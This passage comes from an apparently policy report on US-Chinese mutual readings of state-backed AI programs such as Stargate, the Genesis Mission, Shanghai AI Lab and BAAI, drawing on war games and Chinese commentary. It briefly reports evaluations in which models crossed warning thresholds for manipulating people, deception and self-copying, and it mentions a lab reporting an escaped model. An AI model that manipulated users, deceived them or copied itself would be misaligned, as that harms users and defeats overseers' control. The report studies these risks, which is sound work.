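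Qi is more guarded. He thinks the two countries might eventually share some information about testing and algorithm safety, but that understanding a common risk will not cancel out the effects of mutual suspicion. A rival could also copy the lab itself. If China built a safety lab modeled on an American one, the imitation might be sincere, but officials in Washington would have to judge its purpose.

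Katzke and Futerman make the strongest case for negotiating. They believe that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which is another name for the coordination game in RAND's model, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89 percent sure that its rival is racing. Even a very suspicious state could therefore do better by holding back, but only because Katzke and Futerman assume that winning the race is worth so little. A state that expected to control its superintelligence would value racing alone much more.

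They also think that inspectors could enforce an agreement, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. A national safety lab would complicate this, because it would have no customers, just like a superintelligence project, but would have a legitimate reason to train huge models, as companies do. Negotiators who wanted to ban superintelligence projects would have to write an exception for safety labs and then police it, much as nuclear agreements have to deal with countries that enrich uranium for power stations.

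Smaller agreements may be easier to reach. Stokes wants the possible arrival of AGI on the agenda for US-China talks. Qi proposes a narrow emergency channel for finding out whether a dangerous AI malfunction is real, contained, disguised or still spreading. Each side would send the other a few facts, such as when the event happened, which sectors it affected and what its government had done to contain it, without assigning blame. A safety lab could use the channel to report an escaped model before anyone abroad mistook the escape for an attack.

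American hawks distrust negotiation because they think China would use it to slow its rivals, whatever the lab is doing. An analysis from NIPP, a defense think tank near Washington, says that China knows it is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, and gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. On this view, a Chinese complaint about an American safety lab would be a delaying tactic. That is hard to rule out, since China would make the same complaint whether it was truly frightened or merely behind.

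Finally, a rival could ignore the lab, which makes sense if AI changes the balance of power gradually. Stokes argues that neither country would automatically dominate by building AGI, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength, and might fail. Katzke and Futerman also accept that other states could keep up if progress were gradual. Beijing could then concentrate on adoption and let the Americans spend their money. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a related recommendation that the United States become more resilient without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. But if Hendrycks and his colleagues are right about recursion, ignoring the lab would be a serious mistake, because a trailing state might have only months to change its mind.

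### War games

Researchers have also had people act out these choices in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that grew out of role-play at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. It usually has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything it thinks of, and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree" of possible AI advances. No team knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves all the moves at once, partly by comparing the teams' budgets and their soft, hard and cyber power. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

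International agreements, and challenges to them, came up repeatedly in the games. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Katzke and Futerman quote the facilitators' explanation that no treaty guaranteed other states' autonomy once such AI existed, so those states could see its deployment as a threat to their existence. This suggests that a state building a safety lab might calm its rivals more by promising limits on how it would use powerful AI than by explaining its reasons for training it.

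The games also gave players a reason to distrust claims about safety. Companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. A player who had seen this would probably be skeptical of a state that announced a safety lab.

These findings are three senior facilitators' recollections of almost 200 hours of play, which an expert gathered in structured interviews. "Sometimes" in such an account doesn't give the rate at which trailing states attack. The game also begins in race-like conditions and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so it is better evidence of how a race might turn violent than of whether one would start.

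A series of exercises at the research organization RAND comes closer to the safety lab's situation, because one scenario begins with a rival state's AI program. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of this scenario, called Two Moonshots. Participants acted as advisers to the US president, with someone playing the national security advisor. American intelligence told them that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

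The participants' recommendations depended largely on what they already believed about AGI. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to hinder its program or speed up American work, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who expected the first country to reach AGI to keep its lead favored a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Many proposed capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

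The $200 billion that set off this debate is less than a third of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026. A Chinese official might find it odd that Americans would treat a Chinese program of that size as a crisis. But the program in the scenario also had a deadline, a single goal and the Communist Party's backing, and the participants may have reacted to those as much as to the money.

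Two Moonshots does not address disguise, because its intelligence reports state the program's aim outright. Participants still wanted their government to be able to check technical claims, including the 12-month timetable. They would presumably also have wanted it to be able to check a claim that a Chinese lab existed only to study safety. Participants who feared losing control of AI might have welcomed such a lab, while those who feared China might have called it a cover story.

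RAND's players are better informed than most survey respondents. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion exercise about AI-designed viruses that drew 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists over ten runs. If Two Moonshots attracted groups of the same size, it involved about 70 people. But no team responded on China's behalf, and an American team in that role would have acted on American ideas about China. Players also risk nothing when they recommend a cyberattack, and they decide in an afternoon what a real government might argue about for months.

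Role-play is still useful for finding options and showing which disagreements matter. Rich Girven of RAND values the sessions because they record how people discuss, decide and hesitate. With some changes, they could also test the effect of the safety label. Half the groups could read that China's $200 billion program was meant to reach AGI, and the other half that it was a safety lab with the same data centers and deadline for its first frontier model. Six runs would be too few to compare, but RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of such simulations. If both halves recommended the same response, the safety label would have made no difference even to people who had time to discuss it.

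## How China has read American state-backed AI programs

No team played China in RAND's exercises, but Chinese researchers have published their views of two real government-backed American programs. Stargate is a privately financed data center plan that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025. The Genesis Mission is a program that the Energy Department has led since November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Neither is a safety lab, but in both cases Chinese observers saw Washington support very large computing projects and had to work out their purpose.

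### Stargate in an Academy of Sciences paper

Three months after the Stargate announcement, Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences assessed the project in a Chinese science policy journal. Their paper is Li and Yang (2025), *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* ("Challenges and lessons of the US Stargate Project for China's AI development"). They work at an institute that advises the government on science and technology, and they wrote the paper under a science ministry commission on how to build a national system of science planning. The commission's number dates from 2024, before the Stargate announcement, so the ministry had probably asked for work on planning in general rather than a study of Stargate. The paper comes from people close to those who write China's science plans, but it is not a government position.

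Li and Yang describe Stargate as a long-term American strategy that joins government, companies and research institutes to speed up the development of AGI and secure American dominance. They say it gives AI the same priority as defense projects and has explicit goals for competing with China. They also say it includes multiyear government contracts, an agency to audit the spending, tax breaks, limits on foreign investors' board seats and a national framework for AI ethics.

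Hardly any of this is part of Stargate, a venture for building data centers. Li and Yang themselves name Oracle, OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank as its funders. Their twelve references cover subjects such as cloud computing, robot financial advisers and data security, and include no document from Stargate, its owners or the White House.

Some of the features Li and Yang list resemble the advice that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave Congress in November 2024. The commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI that would include multiyear contracts for AI companies and the Pentagon's top priority rating for AI supplies. Li and Yang appear to have mixed this advice, which Congress had not taken, with a private construction plan.

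Li and Yang made a similar mistake about export controls. They write that Stargate further tightened American restrictions on chips, and describe rules from January 13, 2025, that sorted countries into three tiers with China in the lowest. The Biden administration issued those rules a week before Trump took office. *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"), a study of Trump's AI strategy by Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo (2026), reports that Trump's officials scrapped them that May. Li and Yang had combined the decisions of two opposed administrations and three companies into one plan, which is the bias toward seeing central direction that Jervis described.

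Their suspicion still had some basis. In its announcement, OpenAI said Stargate would secure American leadership in AI and help protect national security, and it named AGI as something the partners hoped to build. Cai and Wang, who cite that announcement, correct Li and Yang's picture of who owns Stargate. They say the companies are putting up $500 billion over four years, while the government offers quick land approvals, secure energy, diplomatic support and favorable policies. But they still see Stargate as part of an American effort to turn AI into state power.

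### What Li and Yang wanted China to do

Li and Yang recommend that the state spend a larger share of its budget on basic AI research and use special funds to attract private capital. They want it to keep extending "East Data, West Computing", a program that places data centers in China's western provinces, so that companies have more compute for training large models. They also propose tax breaks and subsidized loans for AI companies, generous offers to Chinese experts abroad, and closer work between universities and industry, citing Huawei's development of 5G as the example.

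If Beijing followed this advice, it would accelerate by putting more money and compute into AI. But Li and Yang also ask for regular safety inspections of AI systems, stronger protection for critical infrastructure and closer supervision of data and algorithms. They do not suggest cutting safety checks to save time, starting a secret project or responding militarily.

They treat Stargate as a model as much as a threat. The lessons they list include setting a clear national goal, concentrating resources and giving private companies a leading role. They probably didn't need Stargate to reach these conclusions, though. In August 2024, three other researchers at the same institute had already called for more planning, money and policy support for AI in science (Yang, Li and Xiao 2024, *AI赋能科学研究的基本特征及政策与管理趋势研究*). Advisers on science planning always have a reason to recommend more of it, and a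 foreign program helps them make the case.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he wrote that the United States was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which he said had helped win the Second World War and laid the foundation for the Energy Department and its laboratories.

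The order puts the energy secretary in charge of building an "American Science and Security Platform" to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) for particular sciences. They would also build AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of the platform.

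The order provided no new money, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In July 2026, however, the White House put federal commitments at more than $5 billion, a figure Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reported to Chinese readers. The Department of Energy (2026) announced another $800 million from partners, partly as computing time and access to models. The total is less than 1 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend this year, so Genesis is large for a science program but small for an attempt to reach AGI first.

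### Weapons work and open models

Genesis also serves the Energy Department's work on nuclear warheads. In February 2026 the department published 26 problems for the program to work on. Seven of them concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Some of the seven are defensive, such as detecting a nuclear attack, tracing the origin of radioactive material and using satellite images to spot illicit trade in it.

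Other projects concern the arsenal. AI would search the department's old records, which include the results of classified weapons tests as well as unclassified nuclear research, some of it still in handwritten notes or on film. Another system would schedule and steer experiments in which giant X-ray machines film imploding mock weapon materials. One project aims to speed up work on modernized weapons by improving the handover between warhead designers and producers. Nobody proposes to let AI decide on a launch. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of international security, sees the program as another step in the long use of computers in weapons work.

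Bahrad Sokhansanj, who used to work at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told the magazine that much of the remaining science also has military uses. A particle accelerator, for instance, can help show how particles inside a weapon behave. The Department of Energy's public web page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), lists national security as one of the program's three fields, and the department's fact sheet on model building says that the work extends across the department and its nuclear weapons agency. A Chinese analyst could therefore correctly call Genesis partly military without claiming that the science was a disguise.

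On August 7, 2026, however, the Department of Energy launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science, which anyone can download and run. The first is Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1* explains that Arcee, an American company, will find the compute and train the model, while government scientists will supply data, set the tasks and judge the results.

The model will learn in copies of real research settings, with old code, conflicting logs and half-finished simulations. Its developers want it to carry a task from plan to report, recover when a tool fails and leave a record another scientist can check. People will have to approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model will not have general access to the department's systems. Arcee plans to release the weights with a technical report.

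This is the closest any American program has come to a government training run that foreigners could inspect afterward. A Chinese engineer could test what the finished model can do, although the department had not announced its size as of August. The engineer could not learn what other models the laboratories use. Government reviewers decide which data may leave the laboratories, so the weapons archives would presumably stay there.

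The program's suppliers also connect it to the armed forces. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department chose Reflection AI, another American developer of open models, to supply models to its national laboratories. Three weeks earlier, Cai and Wang note, Reflection was one of seven companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon for work on its most secret networks. Companies commonly sell to several agencies, so this doesn't prove a joint plan. But an intelligence analyst would record the connection, and one inclined to see central direction would give it a lot of weight.

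### Chinese readings of Genesis

In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University's center for AI governance in Shanghai compare Genesis to Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Judging by the strength of the policy and the scale of the organization, they consider it a nationwide mobilization rather than an ordinary adjustment to science planning. They expect it to change American research and the future contest over technology.

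Cai and Wang repeat this judgment, but not independently, because Wang Yibo also helped write the Fudan analysis. They also argue that earlier administrations treated AI as a tool for keeping the United States ahead, while Trump treats it as a component of national power and an expression of his own power. They group Genesis with chip subsidies, AI lessons in schools and exports of American AI systems. They advise China to develop its own technology, work with developing countries and take a larger part in writing international rules, but do not ask it to match the program.

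Li Yan rejects the comparison. Li directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that foreign scholars commonly link to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025) appeared on China-US Focus, a website that publishes in English and Chinese for foreign readers.

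Li argues that the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort with a single goal, which concentrated money could reach. AI progress, in Li's view, comes from many people repeatedly improving data, algorithms and computing power, and no country can keep it to itself. Li also doubts that Washington will sustain its effort, because Trump has cut research budgets and has limited time in office, the power grid is under strain, and agencies, universities and companies will not easily share data. The analysts at CSIS have similar worries about staff, data and coordination. Li concludes that the Manhattan label is "little more than a political rallying point".

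Although Trump named no country, Li finds the order "clearly aimed at challenges from China". Li also writes that Trump acknowledged in it that American science lags behind China's, but the order contains no such admission and does not mention China. Even a specialist at a well-connected institute, writing two weeks after the order with its text freely available, read into it a statement it does not contain.

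The commentator Zhang Zhipeng makes a sharper case against American capacity in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, published in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. He points out that in the 1940s the government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, whereas now it has to negotiate for data and technology that companies own, which makes it a "mere tenant". He also counts six places where the order launching the mission makes the work depend on available funds. Events since then have weakened his point about money. His point about ownership has held up better, since a company, Arcee, will train the first Genesis model. But the model will have open weights, so the laboratories will be able to keep and run it for as long as they like.

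These critics disagree with the Fudan group about whether the United States can carry out its plan, but they are no less suspicious of its aims. A program that looks hostile gives a rival government less reason to accelerate if it also looks unlikely to work. Rejecting the Manhattan comparison may therefore reduce the pressure to accelerate, even when the writer deeply distrusts American motives.

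The popular press was friendlier than either camp. Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology site, ran an article in August 2026 that calls Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI era. The writer uses the phrase to convey the program's ambition, says little about threats and does not mention weapons. Most of the article describes the first 278 projects, which officials chose from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, and one $60 million project aims to use AI to help design, build and run a nuclear reactor. The writer also reports scientists' doubts about whether nine months is long enough for basic research.

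Three days later the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech published a detailed and almost entirely neutral account of the open models plan, which Sina republished as *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段* (2026). The article explained that the energy department was in charge because it runs 17 national laboratories and 28 research facilities that serve more than 43,000 scientists a year, and so has the computers, the data and the instruments for checking a model's predictions. It also said that a few companies own the most advanced models while the government holds much of the best scientific data, and that Genesis is meant to bring the two together rather than simply train the largest model.

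Researchers at the Academy of Sciences studied the program as something China might imitate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *对美国创世纪计划26个挑战的关键问题及AI解决方案的分析*, examined each of the department's 26 problems, including the weapons problems. They recorded the need behind each one, the scientific difficulty and the proposed AI methods, then drew lessons for China's own strategy for AI in science. They posted the study in March 2026, about a month after the American list appeared. Most of them work at the Academy's library and information center, where staff routinely follow foreign research.

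### The case against nuclear analogies

Chinese scholars had criticized comparisons between AI and nuclear technology before Trump made his. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, 2025), whose title refers to getting past the "trap" of the nuclear analogy, appeared in a Peking University journal of international politics. Su and Jia both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and a state social science grant supported their work.

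Su and Jia think people compare nuclear weapons and AI because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but that does not make them alike. Nuclear weapons came from a few closely guarded laboratories, need scarce materials and have a narrow range of uses. AI grows through open software and spreads into every industry. Nuclear inspectors know what the danger is and have to find out where it is, whereas nobody can say in advance what all the dangers of AI will be. Su and Jia add that the comparison evokes the Cold War, although China and the United States depend on each other economically in a way the Soviet Union and the United States never did.

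They describe how the analogy could feed an arms race and so accelerate AI development. If both governments believe that one of them must win, every dispute, even one over technical rules, seems to decide the future world order. A frightened public makes it harder for leaders to back down. Countries may also remember that the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted states that had not yet tested nuclear weapons. If they expect similar rules for AI, they have a reason to get ahead before those rules take effect.

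That last mechanism could affect a safety lab whose founders meant well. Hammond called his proposal a Manhattan Project and hoped it would lead to an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. An official in Beijing could conclude from this that the United States would build the most powerful models first and then write a treaty to stop others from doing so. The sensible response would be for China to build quickly, even if the official fully believed that the lab cared about safety.

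Su and Jia also observe that people often choose an analogy because it suits a policy they already want. They accuse American hawks of using the Cold War this way, and Li Yan makes the same charge against the White House in the remark about a rallying point. But their objection would apply less to Hammond's lab than to AI in general, because a few secret government sites holding something too dangerous to release would have a good deal in common with Los Alamos.

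### Whether China accelerated

On December 23, 2025, a month after Trump's order, China launched an AI system for scientific research. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a report from the South China Morning Post, presented it as a rival to Genesis. A scientist describes a task in ordinary language, and the system divides it into steps, assigns computing power, runs simulations, analyzes the results and writes a report. It runs on the National Supercomputing Network, which links more than 30 computing centers and serves over a thousand institutions. The network's operators say work that took a day now takes about an hour.

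It would be easy to conclude that Genesis provoked China into building this. The order of events makes that unlikely.

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The science ministry starts a program for AI-driven research | |
| 2023 to April 2024 | The National Supercomputing Network starts up and opens its platform in Tianjin | |
| March 2024 | Premier Li Qiang announces an "AI+" initiative in his annual report | |
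| August 2024 | Academy researchers ask for more planning and money for AI in science | |
| January 2025 | | Trump announces Stargate |
| April 2025 | Li and Yang publish their paper on Stargate | |
| August 2025 | Beijing issues its national "AI+" plan, which calls for faster scientific discovery through AI | |
| November 24, 2025 | | Trump launches Genesis |
| December 23, 2025 | China launches its AI science system | |
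| February 2026 | | The Energy Department publishes its 26 problems |
| March 2026 | Academy researchers publish their study of the 26 problems | |

Genesis cannot have caused the AI+ plan, which came three months earlier, or the supercomputing network, which is older still. The December system depends on that network and supports nearly 100 kinds of scientific work, so engineers are very unlikely to have put it together in the 29 days after Genesis. At most, Genesis might have affected the launch date or publicity. The newspaper described a contest with Genesis, but the two Chinese scientists quoted in its report spoke about better tools and a new way of organizing research, and neither mentioned the United States.

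The premier announced the AI+ initiative ten months before Trump presented Stargate at the White House, but the AI+ plan came seven months after Stargate, so Stargate could have had some influence on the plan. Li and Yang's advice to spread AI through manufacturing, medicine, finance and agriculture resembles the plan's general approach. A stronger claim would need evidence that officials enlarged a budget or moved a deadline because of an American program, and the dates don't provide that.

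The same report also calls Genesis "Washington's answer" to the AI+ plan, which would make the American program the reaction. Li Yan and the analysts at CSIS likewise see China's scientific progress as one reason for Genesis. Each program could therefore be read as a reply to the other, though both governments had their own reasons to use AI in science. In terms of the earlier calculation, China would probably have launched its system in late 2025 even without Genesis, so the launch is very weak evidence that China was reacting to it.

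The supercomputing network pools China's existing machines, but it serves a thousand users with separate tasks, not one enormous training run. China's other visible reactions to Genesis have been commentary and close study. Both require few resources, and a rival that was only curious would do the same.

### From science programs to a safety lab

Trump said openly that he wanted to win a race, so Stargate and Genesis did not test how Chinese readers would treat a lab that claimed to exist for safety. Li Yan and the Fudan group both accepted that Genesis was about scientific research but still regarded it as a bid for technological supremacy. A Chinese analyst might similarly accept that an American lab was studying safety and conclude that the United States wanted safe AI in order to stay ahead.

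In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model proved unusually good at cyberattacks, and the New York Times reported that the administration was considering government review of new models. Cai and Wang interpret this safety measure as an effort to protect Trump's power, because they think he supports companies that strengthen it and restrains those that might threaten it. They had a recent example from March, when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

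Chinese writers seem to have understood American programs better when they had better documents to work from. Li and Yang cited nothing from Stargate and filled the gaps with features from other American plans. DeepTech's writer had detailed announcements about Genesis-Science-1, including what the model would be unable to do, and described it accurately and without alarm. The comparison is imperfect because a technology journalist has less reason than a policy adviser to look for threats, and Genesis-Science-1 is a much smaller project than Stargate's $500 billion of data centers. Still, a government founding a safety lab could publish the lab's charter, budget and chain of command on the first day, in both Chinese and English, at almost no cost.

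Published opinions may also differ from what officials hear in private. An institute that wants money for Chinese AI has reason to stress the American threat. A writer addressing foreigners in English may prefer to sound unworried, because alarm would suggest that the American program was working. Censorship also discourages public criticism of Beijing's own plans. Tsinghua University's security center and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues, so some Chinese experts have been able to question Americans directly. But the participants do not decide China's budgets, and the intelligence services' assessments of Genesis are secret.

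Some of the suspicion was warranted, and a safety lab could easily justify more. If Washington took Hammond's advice today and put the lab under the Energy Department, Chinese analysts could correctly point out that the same department runs Genesis, and that the lab might share supercomputers and staff with laboratories that use AI to modernize warheads. Housing the lab in an agency without weapons work would remove that objection, but the lab would then have to buy or build the computers that the Energy Department already has.

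## How the United States has read Chinese state-backed AI labs

China has several state-backed labs that train their own AI models and publish research on AI safety. They are the closest thing that exists to the safety lab Hammond proposed, but they differ from it because building better models is a large part of their work. Americans have had several years to form a view of them.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

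The Shanghai city government founded the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in July 2020 with Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the facial recognition company SenseTime, according to LabIndex's directory entry *PJLab*. The entry puts the lab's budget at $700 million to $1.1 billion a year but cites no source. If that is roughly right, its budget is at least seventy times what the American testing center had in mid-2025. The lab trains the InternLM family of language models and releases their weights.

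Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, once led research at IBM's Watson Group. According to the *Profile* of the lab by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, he wants to build AGI and also wants strong safety rules for frontier models. Under his "AI-45° Law", developers plot a model's capability against its safety and stay near the diagonal, so that the two rise together. A lab that follows the rule has to hold its models back if its safety research is slow, but it can go as fast as it likes if it believes its safety work has kept up. Whether an American finds the rule reassuring would depend on whether they trust the lab's safety measurements.

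Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests 18 models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks, deceiving their users and copying themselves to other machines. It sets a "yellow line" as an early warning for most of the dangers, and a "red line" beyond which developers should suspend work on a model or its release. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulating people, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-copying. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical weapons. Newer models scored gradually worse on safety in some areas.

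Eight of the 18 models were Chinese, nine were American and one was French. None was the lab's own, so the results do not show how dangerous its training runs are. But the researchers ran some of their tests on free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, which makes that part of the work easy for foreigners to repeat.

American specialists in Chinese AI policy have noticed this work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* credits "a key state-backed lab" with evaluations that build on the best foreign practice, but adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, also took an interest in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May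 2026 to hold talks on AI, Matt Sheehan published *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bodies involved. He leaned toward starting the talks with ways to test models for threats that cross borders.

Officials who decide on restrictions give much more weight to a lab's partners than to its safety papers. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, the lab's two founding universities, to its research blacklist (Frontado, 2026, *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*). This extended the restrictions beyond institutions with military links. Scholars at the two universities wrote the analysis of Genesis as a national mobilization and the critique of nuclear analogies, so the blacklist may make it harder for Americans to talk to some of the people who study these misreadings.

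Similar names can also mislead readers. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) describes two state-backed labs, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, as partners of China's surveillance system. Zhejiang Lab works with six military institutes, and the Shanghai institute's director came from a state defense electronics company. A congressional aide reading quickly could easily confuse the Shanghai institute with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which is a separate organization.

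### The Beijing Academy and the Entity List

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 with support from the city government and the science ministry, trains models and releases them for free. It has also been one of China's main hosts for foreign safety researchers. In March 2024 it hosted a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI development. A year later, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so suppliers need a license to send it American goods and technology.

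The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the department, gave its grounds for listing the academy in two sentences of *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). It wrote that the academy and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernization. It added that they had developed "large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes". It did not name the models, the chips or any military customer, or say which organization had done what. Their listed addresses include rooms on the same floor of one Beijing building, so they may well be connected, but the bureau did not describe any connection.

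The legal standard for listing an organization is fairly low. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. They do not have to publish those facts or invite comment beforehand. A committee from several departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a mistaken listing is easier to make than to correct.

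The academy called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" (MLex, *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion*, 2025) and described itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*). "Non-governmental" overstates its independence, given who founded it. In its defense, the academy pointed to its release of about 200 open models, with some 600 million downloads, and to its part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). The bureau's explanation for the listing does not mention safety.

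The academy's reply does not refute the charge, because an organization can host safety meetings and also build models for an army. But the public evidence for the charge is thin. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) concluded that the Chinese military very likely uses models from DeepSeek, Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, "among others", and the academy could be one of the others. Even proof that soldiers used one of the academy's models would reveal little about its intentions, because anyone can download them. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* reports that Chinese military researchers have adapted Llama, the American company Meta's open model, for intelligence work, but this does not show that Meta works for the Chinese military. The US government may have better evidence that it keeps secret, which the academy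 cannot answer without seeing it.

The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) warned that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The listing was the second of its kind that year, after the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed Zhipu AI in January. Zhipu makes the GLM models and grew out of Tsinghua University. The law firm Thompson Hine summarizes the grounds for its listing as advancing China's military modernization through AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no basis in fact and would not substantially harm its business, according to *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* (Zhang, 2025).

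In November 2026, staff from the company, now called Z.AI, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They wrote it with the Chinese safety group Concordia AI, which had also helped write Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework. Its note on contributors refers to Z.AI's "AGI mission" and its hopes for Chinese-made large models. Americans could quote the document as evidence of either a sincere interest in safety or a race to AGI.

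### Inferring intent in Wuhan

Analysts without access to a lab have to work from what it and its sponsors publish. For *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), Hannas, Chang and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used newspapers, institute websites, staff biographies, city statistics and government funding guides. Hannas was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China.

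They argue that state-backed researchers are using Wuhan to test a route to AGI that relies less on giant language models and more on AI learning by acting in a real or simulated environment. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced a platform there in 2021 for "autonomously controllable AGI". A second institute, led by Peking University, is building a simulator of a whole society, which its chief scientist says could help officials govern large cities and monitor the movement of people.

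Much of this evidence is strong because the researchers say openly that they are trying to reach AGI, which a disguised program would not do. The argument is weaker where Hannas and colleagues infer coordination. They attach "special importance" to both institutes being in the same high-tech zone, and think it may be significant that two brain research centers are there too. But cities create such zones to bring subsidized institutes together, so these would probably be neighbors even without a joint plan. The bias Jervis described, toward seeing central direction, may be at work here, as it was when Li and Yang described Stargate, although Hannas and colleagues have more than eighty endnotes and Li and Yang had twelve references.

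Hannas and colleagues write that Wuhan's central cluster supports the training of frontier models, and that its AI center reached 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, in September 2024. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about one petaflop in the arithmetic usual for AI training. If the center counts the same way, it has the equivalent of about 400 H100s, fewer than the 512 that would be ample for testing models. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier, it would need about twenty years to reach 10²⁶ operations. All the city's centers together were due to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months if they worked as one machine, but they are separate installations with many other users. A center this small would make a conventional frontier run there very unlikely, though it does not disprove a plan to reach AGI by learning from less data.

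Fudan University has set up an institute to build AI "whose behavior follows human values". From an American safety lab, that would pass as a description of alignment. Hannas and colleagues cite it as a sign that the Wuhan approach is spreading, and argue that developers instill values in these systems partly to protect the Communist Party's priorities. They have good reason to worry, since Chinese rules already require recommendation algorithms to promote socialist values, and the Chinese word for safety also means security. A Chinese safety lab would publish a lot of research on making an AI obey its makers, which might reassure American readers about accidents but alarm them about the makers.

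Hannas and colleagues recommend close monitoring of the project. They also suggest that China's rapid use of AI in industry could spur the United States to do the same, and warn that a country preoccupied with AI safety might be out-competed. Like Li and Yang, they use a foreign program to argue for doing more at home.

### Civil-military fusion

The best argument for American suspicion is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi made central to his defense policy. It aims to give the armed forces access to civilian technology and to open military contracts to civilian suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), also from CSET, looks for the policy's effects in 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024.

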